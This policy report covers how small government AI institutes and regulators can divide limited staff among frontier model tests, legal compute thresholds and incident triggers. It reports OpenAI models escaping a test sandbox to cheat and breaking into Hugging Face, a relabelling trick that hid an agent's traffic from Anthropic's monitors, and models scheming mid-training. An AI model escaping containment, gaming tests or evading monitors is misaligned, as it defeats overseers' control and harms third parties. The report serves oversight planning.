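| Standard, over 20 business days | 20 people, 4 weeks | 80 | 55 |
| Deep, with full expert probing | 20 people, 8 weeks | 160 | 109 |

AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, could just about run the standard test on everything if it gave up half its other work. CAISI could not, because its $10 million would pay for 40 people and no computing if each person costs $250,000 a year with overheads.

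Averages also understate the staff needed in busy weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them on 22 September, and three standard tests at once would need 60 people. The table also leaves out changes made after release, such as giving a model new tools, which AISI has listed as a reason to test again.

### Starting again

Some of this resembles the fixed hours in the simple model of supervision. A bank examiner can build on those hours for years, but a model tester has to repeat many of them with every release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out 12 days later.

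A tester's knowledge of a developer, such as how candid it is and how carefully it monitors its models in use, stays useful longer than knowledge of a single model. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. Unlike a large bank's supervisors, they see each product briefly and see little of the organisation that makes it.

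Developers have a reason to be wary of closer contact, because a tester who works with several of them could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Banks face the same risk when examiners compare them, but they cannot refuse to be examined.

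## How AI laws decide which developers are supervised

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let an office in Brussels inspect AI models offered in the European Union, and their developers can't refuse. In the United States, California's SB 53 has required developers to report to a state office since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027.

All three laws start from a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It resembles the ECB's €30 billion line, but a bank's assets appear in audited accounts, while a developer often keeps its training compute secret.

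| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Other tests | The European Commission can add or remove models | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Supervising office | AI Office, in the European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
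| Who pays for it | EU budget | State budget | Large developers, through a fee |

### Getting onto the European list

The AI Act divides general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, into two tiers. Every developer must document its model. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations.

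A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets this test, or after it learns that the model will. It can argue that the model isn't a systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also add a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission considers factors such as benchmark results and the number of users, and the Act presumes a wide reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Six months after the Commission adds a model this way, the developer can ask for a reassessment.

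The ECB's system also has a fixed threshold, an exception that the firm has to argue for, and a power to supervise firms below the threshold. But a bank usually takes years to grow past €30 billion in assets, while a developer can pass 10^25 operations in a single training run.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, so outsiders should know which developers are in the upper tier. The American government tells outsiders less about its "covered frontier models".

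### A staff of 36

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under the Act, the office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and get access to it (Article 92), order a developer to correct faults (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

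The unit with these powers had 36 people in late July, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In September, the New York Times put the office's safety unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The British institute has nearly three times as many technical staff but can't make anyone cooperate.

Assuming the list has 12 developers, 36 people would be three per developer, compared with about a dozen on a New York Fed team for one large bank. They also could not test every model. Developers release perhaps 30 models a year, and at the earlier estimate of 80 person-weeks for a standard test, they could test only about 20, even if they did nothing else.

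The AI Office has begun by writing to developers, and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. A letter takes the office far less time than a test, and the answers can help it decide where a test is worthwhile. But the answers come from the firm itself, as a bank's data returns do.

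The office has other ways to stretch its staff. It has opened channels for public complaints, reports from businesses that build on a model, and whistleblowers. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and the Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate models. Whistleblowers may be the most valuable of these, since a developer's engineers know things the office would not learn from a questionnaire.

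The Commission has also used threats, which take even less work. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Such a threat deters developers only if they think the office could build a case, and a very small team would have to gather the strong evidence needed for a recall.

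### Registering in New York

New York classifies any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations as a "frontier developer". According to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, the count includes the original training run and later additions such as fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Frontier developers with annual revenue above a set threshold, $500 million according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), are "large frontier developers" and have heavier duties.

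Revenue is a rough measure of impact, because a company with many customers can do more harm. A revenue threshold also spares small companies paperwork they can't afford. But it can miss a start-up that raises billions from investors and trains an enormous model before it sells anything.

Large developers must file a disclosure statement with New York and renew it at least every two years. The statute (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*) mainly requires the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. Training compute isn't on the list, but the state office can ask for any other information it requires. It should probably ask for compute, since nobody else will collect it.

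Large developers register with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The law firm Jones Walker notes the department's reputation for aggressive enforcement on cyber security. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT must then publish the names of those that have filed.

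Separately, the attorney general is hiring for a new unit that will take violators to court. Courts can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The large developers each pay a share of the cost of DIGIT's work. Many bank supervisors are funded this way, and it should protect the office from having a budget as small as CAISI's. If the work cost $10 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $2 million. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, and a negligible share for OpenAI.

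However, the penalty for failing to register is only $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fee. A company that ignored the requirement for a year would owe $365,000 in penalties, less than 0.1 percent of the smallest qualifying revenue. The public list may be a stronger incentive to register than the fine.

### Reporting in California

California uses the same compute and revenue tests, but gives the job to its Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. Developers send it reports of critical safety incidents, and large developers also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers pay no fee under SB 53. The office has hired at least one specialist, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a think-tank report on carrying out the law, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

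*Trust but Verify* treats it as an open question which companies the law should cover and how the office should sort incident reports by urgency. The public will learn little about what developers have filed until 2027, when the office starts publishing anonymised yearly summaries.

New York's rules are close to California's, and Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A developer in all three states will answer to three offices, each of which has to learn about the same company. The federal government opposes such state laws. Moses (2026) says in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's law.

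### On the list and still unwatched

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment to cheat on the test. They reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These laws are meant to cover developers like OpenAI, so it is a good case for checking what being on the list achieves.

It achieved very little. Europe's enforcement powers were still days from taking effect, and the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear whether the break-in would have counted anyway. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 mostly counts incidents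 in which someone dies or is hurt, or a catastrophic risk comes about or grows. New York's law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out, so a similar break-in might not count there either.

At a large bank, an examiner who reads internal reports every day might have heard about such an incident even if the bank had no duty to report it. None of the three AI offices has staff inside a developer. The two American laws come slightly closer, because they make large developers write summaries of the risks from models they use internally and send them to the state office. New York will require these summaries every three months, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

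### Strong models under the line

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them considerably fewer, and that these included some that had advanced the frontier. The 10^26 figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent progress to better algorithms. So under the American laws, a model can be among the best in the world without being a "frontier model".

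Anthropic probably stays on both American lists. A company counts as a frontier developer if even one of its models is above the compute threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute, replied to the post and thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models may well have passed it. But many of the duties, such as publishing a report at release, apply to each model separately. Anthropic already publishes safety documents for its smaller models, though another developer in its position might not.

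Nesov's estimates show how hard it is to check the list from outside. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks some took fewer than 10^26. Kaplan says public estimates have typically been too high. An office therefore has to ask developers to find out who belongs on its list.

A fixed compute threshold also weakens as training becomes more efficient, because more capable models fall below it without any change in the law. Fixed asset thresholds have the opposite problem and gradually catch more banks. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train at the end of 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, and would drop below even the European threshold early in 2029.

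Developers can also keep their training runs just below a legal threshold. Economists found no sign of small banks bunching below the size limits for examinations, but a bank's size depends on its customers, while a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, using 9.9 × 10^25 instead of 1.1 × 10^26 would reduce the model's capability very little.

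Five invented developers show what each trigger catches.

| Developer's best model | Training operations | Yearly revenue | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow: among the world's best | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Upper tier | Heavier duties |
| Selby: as good as Marlow's | 7 × 10^25 | $3 billion | Upper tier | Not covered |
| Tarn: as good as Marlow's | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | Upper tier | Lighter duties |
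| Orrin: excellent at hacking, poor at the rest | 8 × 10^24 | $900 million | Upper tier only if the Commission adds it | Not covered |
| Pell: three years behind | 2 × 10^25 | $600 million | Upper tier | Not covered |

The American threshold misses Selby, which is the case Kaplan describes. Europe's lower threshold covers Selby, but also Pell, whose model no longer warrants attention. Pell can ask for an exemption, but someone on a staff of 36 then has to read its argument. Orrin is the hardest case because the Commission can add it only after finding out that its model is good at hacking, and the model's size gives no reason to check.

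Compute remains a useful measure. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the companies with the largest training runs are likely to include most of those worth watching. In 2026 the threshold is a reasonable way to shortlist developers, but it is a poor way to decide which of their models to test.

### Other ways to draw the line

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing developers by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A better algorithm lowers the loss even if the amount of computing stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought loss a much better guide than compute alone. But as Kaplan points out, loss doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning,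 which can include coding and science. Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing limits that companies would set for themselves. A legal trigger based on loss would also need a standard text to measure every model on, which developers would have to keep out of their training data.

California could change its test for which developers to supervise without waiting for a better measure. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

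The state's advisers recommend going further, with measures including baseline standards for all AI developers, compulsory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Standards for all developers would remove the problem of Selby but leave the state with far more companies than its staff could follow.

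Independent testers would do the work that supervisors lack the hours for, presumably at the developers' expense. California has passed a law to approve such testers, but developers don't have to use them, and the approval criteria aren't due until May 2027. A register of AI auditors will follow in 2029. California will need to watch the testers too, because auditors can be unreliable. In Gujarat, they under-reported pollution from the factories they checked.

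New California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer could by then match the best models of late 2026 with about a third of the computing power those models used.

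## Rules a small AI institute could use to divide its attention

An institute can use a compute threshold to decide which developers to watch, but its staff still have to choose which model to test next. They could begin with the largest developer, the most capable model, the model that has changed most since its last test, or the developer whose safeguards they trust least. They could also prioritize releases that nobody can undo, or draw lots.

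To compare these rules, suppose an institute has time for one full test, and four fictional developers each have a new model. Marlow, a leading laboratory, is making a routine update. Tarn, a small start-up, seems to have almost caught up with the leaders in one jump. Wren is about to publish the weights of a strong model. Selby has built the strongest model of the four and lets only its own staff use it. The table gives each model's hacking ability using AISI's measure, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the hardest task the model can reliably finish.

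| | Marlow | Tarn | Wren | Selby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's yearly revenue | $20 billion | $40 million | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Hacking ability at the last test | 14 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours | 14 hours |
| Expected ability now | 15 hours | 12 hours | 11 hours | 22 hours |
| Safeguards | Strong | Thin | Users can remove them | No outsider has tested them |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

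| Rule | Model the institute would test |
|---|---|
| Largest developer first | Marlow's |
| Highest expected capability first | Selby's, or Marlow's if the institute doesn't know about Selby's |
| Biggest change since the last test | Tarn's |
| Least trusted safeguards first | Wren's, then Tarn's |
| Irreversible releases first | Wren's |
| Random draw | Any model on the institute's list |

### Size, capability and change

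Ranking by size is the easiest rule to apply, and a developer's size is a fair guide to how much harm its mistakes could do. But here the institute would use its test on Marlow's update, which is probably much like the model it tested last time. Size works better for dividing the year among developers than for choosing which model to test.

In its first year, the AI Security Institute chose systems by capability, concentrating on those likely to match or beat the best existing ones at general tasks. This rule lets an institute skip many weaker models, but it can miss specialised ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests adding separate thresholds for particular risks. An institute could rank models separately for hacking and biology.

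Giving priority to the models that have changed most saves effort, because old results are still a good guide to a model that has barely changed. This is the only rule that puts Tarn first. It requires an earlier test for comparison, so a developer the institute has never tested must be added to the list some other way. Small changes can also add up. If Marlow gained one hour in each of five updates, no single update would look urgent, so the institute should measure change from the last full test, not the last release.

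Even a small model update deserves some check. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding about one version shouldn't carry over to the next without a review.

### Safeguards, irreversible releases and lots

Ranking developers by their safeguards makes sense in principle, since a capable model behind good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one without them, but the ranking is hard to produce. Several groups grade the safety policies that developers publish, as does *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). But a developer can write a good policy and follow it badly, and *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that developers' claims about how well their safeguards work are often vague. The grades may also penalize developers for admitting weaknesses. Trying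 to break the safeguards gives better evidence.

There is a strong case for testing irreversible releases first, because nobody can recall published weights. Kalkar and colleagues include reversibility among their criteria for deciding which systems need an independent check, along with severity, autonomy and the number and vulnerability of the people affected. But developers publish weak open-weight models all the time, so the institute should ignore releases below a minimum level of capability. Testing also works best before publication, when the institute needs the developer's help. After publication, the institute can only warn people who have to defend their systems.

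A random draw is a poor way to choose the year's only full test, since it could easily send the team to Marlow's update. It is still worth choosing a few light tests at random, as trials suggest for workplace inspections, because the results can show that the institute's rankings are wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that testers already take on some work for what they can learn from it, for instance when a developer offers a new type of access.

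Under a mixed rule, the institute could score every model above the minimum level by the hours of ability it has gained since its last full test, and double the score for open weights. Tarn would score 10, Selby 8, Wren 6 and Marlow 1. If the institute quadrupled the score for open weights instead, Wren would come first with 12. Nobody can measure the right multiplier, so the score is most useful for finding models that clearly don't need a full test, such as Marlow's update, which comes last with either multiplier.

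### Models that stay inside the developer

The institute can't use any of these rules to pick Selby's model if it doesn't know the model exists. Models can be dangerous before release, as when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. According to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems.

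*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation to make developers disclose to the government how they use AI to build new models. An institute could use these disclosures to decide where to look, though the information would still come from the developers.

An institute could also send someone to work inside a company. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that in one case, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitors ignored it. The visit took three person-weeks, compared with about 80 for a standard test of one model. It covered only part of the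 monitoring system, so it could not replace a test of what the models could do.

METR and the research group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. *Embedded Assessments* recommends that outside evaluators work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators. Government institutes could ask for a place on those teams, or at least for the teams' reports.

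Inside access can also show how a model behaved during training. A model may scheme openly halfway through training and then stop showing it, so an institute that tests only finished models would miss the scheming.

### A plan for 52 team-weeks

Suppose the institute keeps one testing team of 12 people at work every week, which requires about 14 on the payroll. That gives it 52 team-weeks a year. A full test takes six team-weeks (72 person-weeks) and a light test takes one (12 person-weeks), close to the earlier estimates. If five leading developers each make two major releases a year, full tests of all ten would take 60 team-weeks, eight more than the team has even if it does nothing else.

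| Work | Team-weeks |
|---|---|
| One full test for each of the five leading developers | 30 |
| A light test of each developer's second release | 5 |
| Light tests of five open-weight models | 5 |
| Reserve for two unplanned full tests | 12 |
| Total | 52 |

Under this plan, Marlow's routine update and Wren's open weights would each get a light test. Selby gets a full test if it is one of the five leading developers, and the institute should ask to run it on Selby's strongest model, whether or not Selby plans to release that model. This takes no extra weeks. Tarn is not on the schedule, so any test of it would have to come out of the reserve.

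Without a reserve, the institute could run eight full tests and four light ones, but a surprise like Tarn's model would then force the team to cancel a test it had promised to somebody else.

The plan treats the five leading developers alike, which is easy to defend to them but probably wasteful. If the fifth is a year behind the others, a light test would suffice, and the five weeks saved would bring the reserve to nearly enough time for three full tests. The simple model of supervisory hours implies this kind of unequal treatment.

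Two major releases a year is also an optimistic assumption, given Anthropic's pace in 2026, so the institute has to decide which releases count as major. It could reasonably base this on how much a model has changed since the last full test. To cover the other releases, it could rerun a small automated set of questions on each developer's public model every month. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar mix, with yearly reviews of things that change slowly, such as a developer's management, extra reviews after releases and incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

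Timing is harder, because a six-week test takes longer than developers usually allow before release. The team could first test for whatever might justify a delay, such as the model's ability to help with biological weapons, and finish the rest after release.

The institute could make two changes without giving up much of the plan. It could use one of the ten light tests on a model picked at random from those it had ranked too low to test. It should also set high token limits for the light hacking tests.

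### What should release the reserve

Some surprises will turn out to be minor, so the first response to each should be cheap. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Trigger | First response | When to run a full test |
|---|---|---|
| Users or training compute triple within six months | Light test, or questions about the next model | The safeguards are weak, or a much stronger model is close |
| Hacking ability seems to have doubled since the last full test | Light test with a high token limit | The light test confirms the jump |
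| A serious incident | Ask for logs and interview staff | The model's own behaviour caused it |
| The head of safety or several safety staff leave within three months | Offer them a confidential interview | They describe a specific danger |
| The developer refuses access | Ask for the reason in writing | The reason is poor and the model is among the strongest |

The growth trigger has to be much higher than the 30 percent a year that would have picked out Silicon Valley Bank, since a successful AI company can easily grow that fast. Growth in users and growth in compute also call for different responses. When a model gains users, a fault would do more harm but the model itself is the same, so checking its safeguards is usually enough. A big rise in training compute suggests that a more capable model is coming, and an institute may need a body like New York's DIGIT to ask for the compute figure.

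A capability jump is the best reason to use the reserve, and the one that would bring in Tarn, but somebody has to notice it first. The clues will mostly be benchmark scores, which the developer chooses to publish and can inflate by training on similar questions. This is the main reason to keep the scheduled tests even if the triggers seem to work well.

After an incident, the quickest way to learn what happened is usually to read the logs and talk to the people involved. If the institute has to negotiate access first, it loses days. *Embedded Assessments* lists faster investigation among the advantages of agreeing terms in advance, so an institute could write an incident clause into each of its testing agreements.

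Departures of safety researchers are the weakest signal on the list. People leave for better pay, to join a friend's new company, or because they are moving house, and none of these reasons justifies six weeks of testing. But a developer may be safe mainly because a few of its people are good at their jobs, like the small bank that relied on an excellent risk officer. A departure therefore justifies a conversation, which takes an hour or two and may reveal something that no test would.

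*Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditing standards already provide. An institute should be more careful, because a refusal doesn't always reflect badly on the developer. The White House, for example, asked for models to be held back from AISI. When a developer has no such excuse, the institute can fairly test the public version after release and publish the result, which also gives other developers a reason to cooperate.

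The light tests also use up the reserve. Six of them take as long as one full test, so an institute that checks every rumour will have no time left for a real surprise. If surprises that deserve a full test arrive at random, averaging two a year, three or more will arrive in about one year in three. If the average is one a year, three or more will arrive in about one year in twelve.

The bar for using the reserve should therefore be high in January and fall during the year. A full test has to start by mid-November to finish by the end of December. If the institute hasn't touched the reserve by September, it could give half of it to the second release that changed most. If nothing has come up by mid-November, the institute can spend the last six weeks of the year writing new test questions, which the plan otherwise leaves no time for.

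### Teams for developers or teams for risks

With 12 testers and five developers, a standing team for each developer would have two or three people. They would know the company well, including which staff give straight answers, but they couldn't cover hacking, biology and deception between them. Three teams of four, each covering one risk, would have the right skills and could compare every model on the same tasks, as the Federal Reserve's horizontal examinations do with banks. But each developer would then have to deal with three teams that didn't know it well.

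Supervisors assign the biggest American banks both dedicated teams and teams that specialise in particular risks, but a small institute can't afford both. It should probably organise its testers by risk and give each developer one named contact, who negotiates access and keeps notes on how the company behaves. Private testers have mostly specialised by risk too. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biology.

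### Sharing the work between countries

Two institutes that followed this plan separately would each spend 30 weeks on full tests of the same five developers. If they split four of the developers evenly between them and both tested the fifth, each would spend 18 weeks and save 12, which would double its reserve. Comparing their results for the fifth would show whether their methods agree.

Each institute would depend on the other's willingness to share information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the UK and US institutes should share some kinds of information with the wider network of national institutes, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants countries with national institutes to work together on the risks of AI that automates AI research, and on their ability to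 verify what developers do. The think tank CEPA says the many international efforts on AI safety have so far produced a "cacophony" and no solutions.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the network's coordinating role has become increasingly nominal because the United States withdrew from joint testing. That seems too strong for the British and American institutes, which tested Kimi K3 together three months later, but it may be right about the other members.

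Still, the White House request in September interrupted AISI's access for 17 days, so an institute shouldn't leave all testing of the most important developers to a partner. Open-weight models are easier to divide between partners because nobody needs permission to test them once they are public.

### Paying private testers

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that private auditors should do most of the work while governments set standards, accredit the auditors and punish bad audits. It says that governments probably can't hire enough specialists or keep up with new models, and that it is useful to divide power over AI oversight between institutions.

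It estimates that the lightest kind of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that the next level, which lasts months and covers the company as well as the model, costs $1 million or more. It calls these estimates very uncertain. CAISSI's $10 million budget would pay for between 16 and 33 audits of the first kind, or at most ten of the second, so developers or an industry levy would probably have to pay.

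American lawmakers are moving towards independent audits and tests of AI developers. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois law that requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, and a Connecticut pilot that lets the state select up to five independent testing organisations. The proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment by a licensed private body every six months. If private auditors tested ten releases a year, the institute could choose one of the tests at random and repeat it in full, which would take six team-weeks. The chance of a repeat would give auditors a reason to do their work properly.

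There may not be enough auditors yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety tests of frontier AI, including staff at government institutes. If a law required many audits at once, many of them could be done badly.

### Growing close to the firms

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that a tester's income depends on the companies it tests. It compares this with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took payment from the firms whose debt they rated. A government institute avoids that problem but still needs access to companies' models, and it may worry that publishing a harsh report will lose it access to the next one.

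Kalkar and colleagues object to evaluators working inside developers, because testing on a company's terms makes it normal for the company to decide what testers look at. They say this has already opened the way to industry capture, and they also cite disputes over what evaluators may publish. The objection is serious, but an evaluator who stays outside can't see Selby's model at all.

*Embedded Assessments* proposes safeguards that would partly protect evaluators' independence. Evaluators would keep editorial control of their reports. Developers could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the removed details mattered. A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from moving straight to a job with the developer.

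A small institute can add some simple precautions. It can write its plan before the year begins and publish it afterwards, so that outsiders can see which tests it dropped. The named contact for a developer shouldn't write the conclusions about that developer, and the institute should appoint a new contact every two or three years. It will lose some knowledge of the company each time, but less than a bank supervisor loses by rotating staff, because AI models change so quickly.

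### Should a tiny institute supervise at all?

Some people think an institute this small should do research instead of watching developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that AISI can no longer count on developers' goodwill. They want it to put more effort into helping British testing firms grow and into research on subjects such as identifying and tracing AI agents. Doing fewer tests before release would free some of its staff, but the two warn against spreading them over too many new tasks.

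British policy already supports part of this. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a plan to build up private testing, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it comes with an £11 million innovation fund. AISI said in October 2026 that it wasn't trying to impose requirements on developers and would work with them on best practice that could later inform formal standards. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Taylor, who set up the American centre, calls for public, standardised testing tools. Public tools are easier to trust, but developers can train on published test questions, so an institute would still need some private ones.

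The strongest argument for research is that many institutes can use the result. Suppose the team spends six weeks on a method that cuts the time needed for every full test by 10 percent. The method would save the institute three weeks a year on its scheduled full tests, so it would take two years to save the six weeks spent on it. If four institutes with similar plans used it, together they would save that time in six months. Several national institutes already use AISI's Inspect.

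A regulator with legal powers could then do the supervising. *Trust but Verify*, a paper by Ziosi and others on California's law, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. This requires someone able to do the checking. The EU's AI Office has the powers but few staff, and Britain has no equivalent office that could take over from AISI.

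Testing and research also depend on each other. AISI found that its token limits were too low by rerunning its own hacking tests, and a research institute that never tested new models would be slow to notice that its methods had stopped working. If a country sets up a regulator, the institute could do the testing and leave the regulator to decide what the developer must change. The institute could also publish unwelcome results more easily, because the developer would have no legal right to refuse the next test. Until there is a regulator, an institute that gave up its 30 weeks of full tests would leave most of that work undone.
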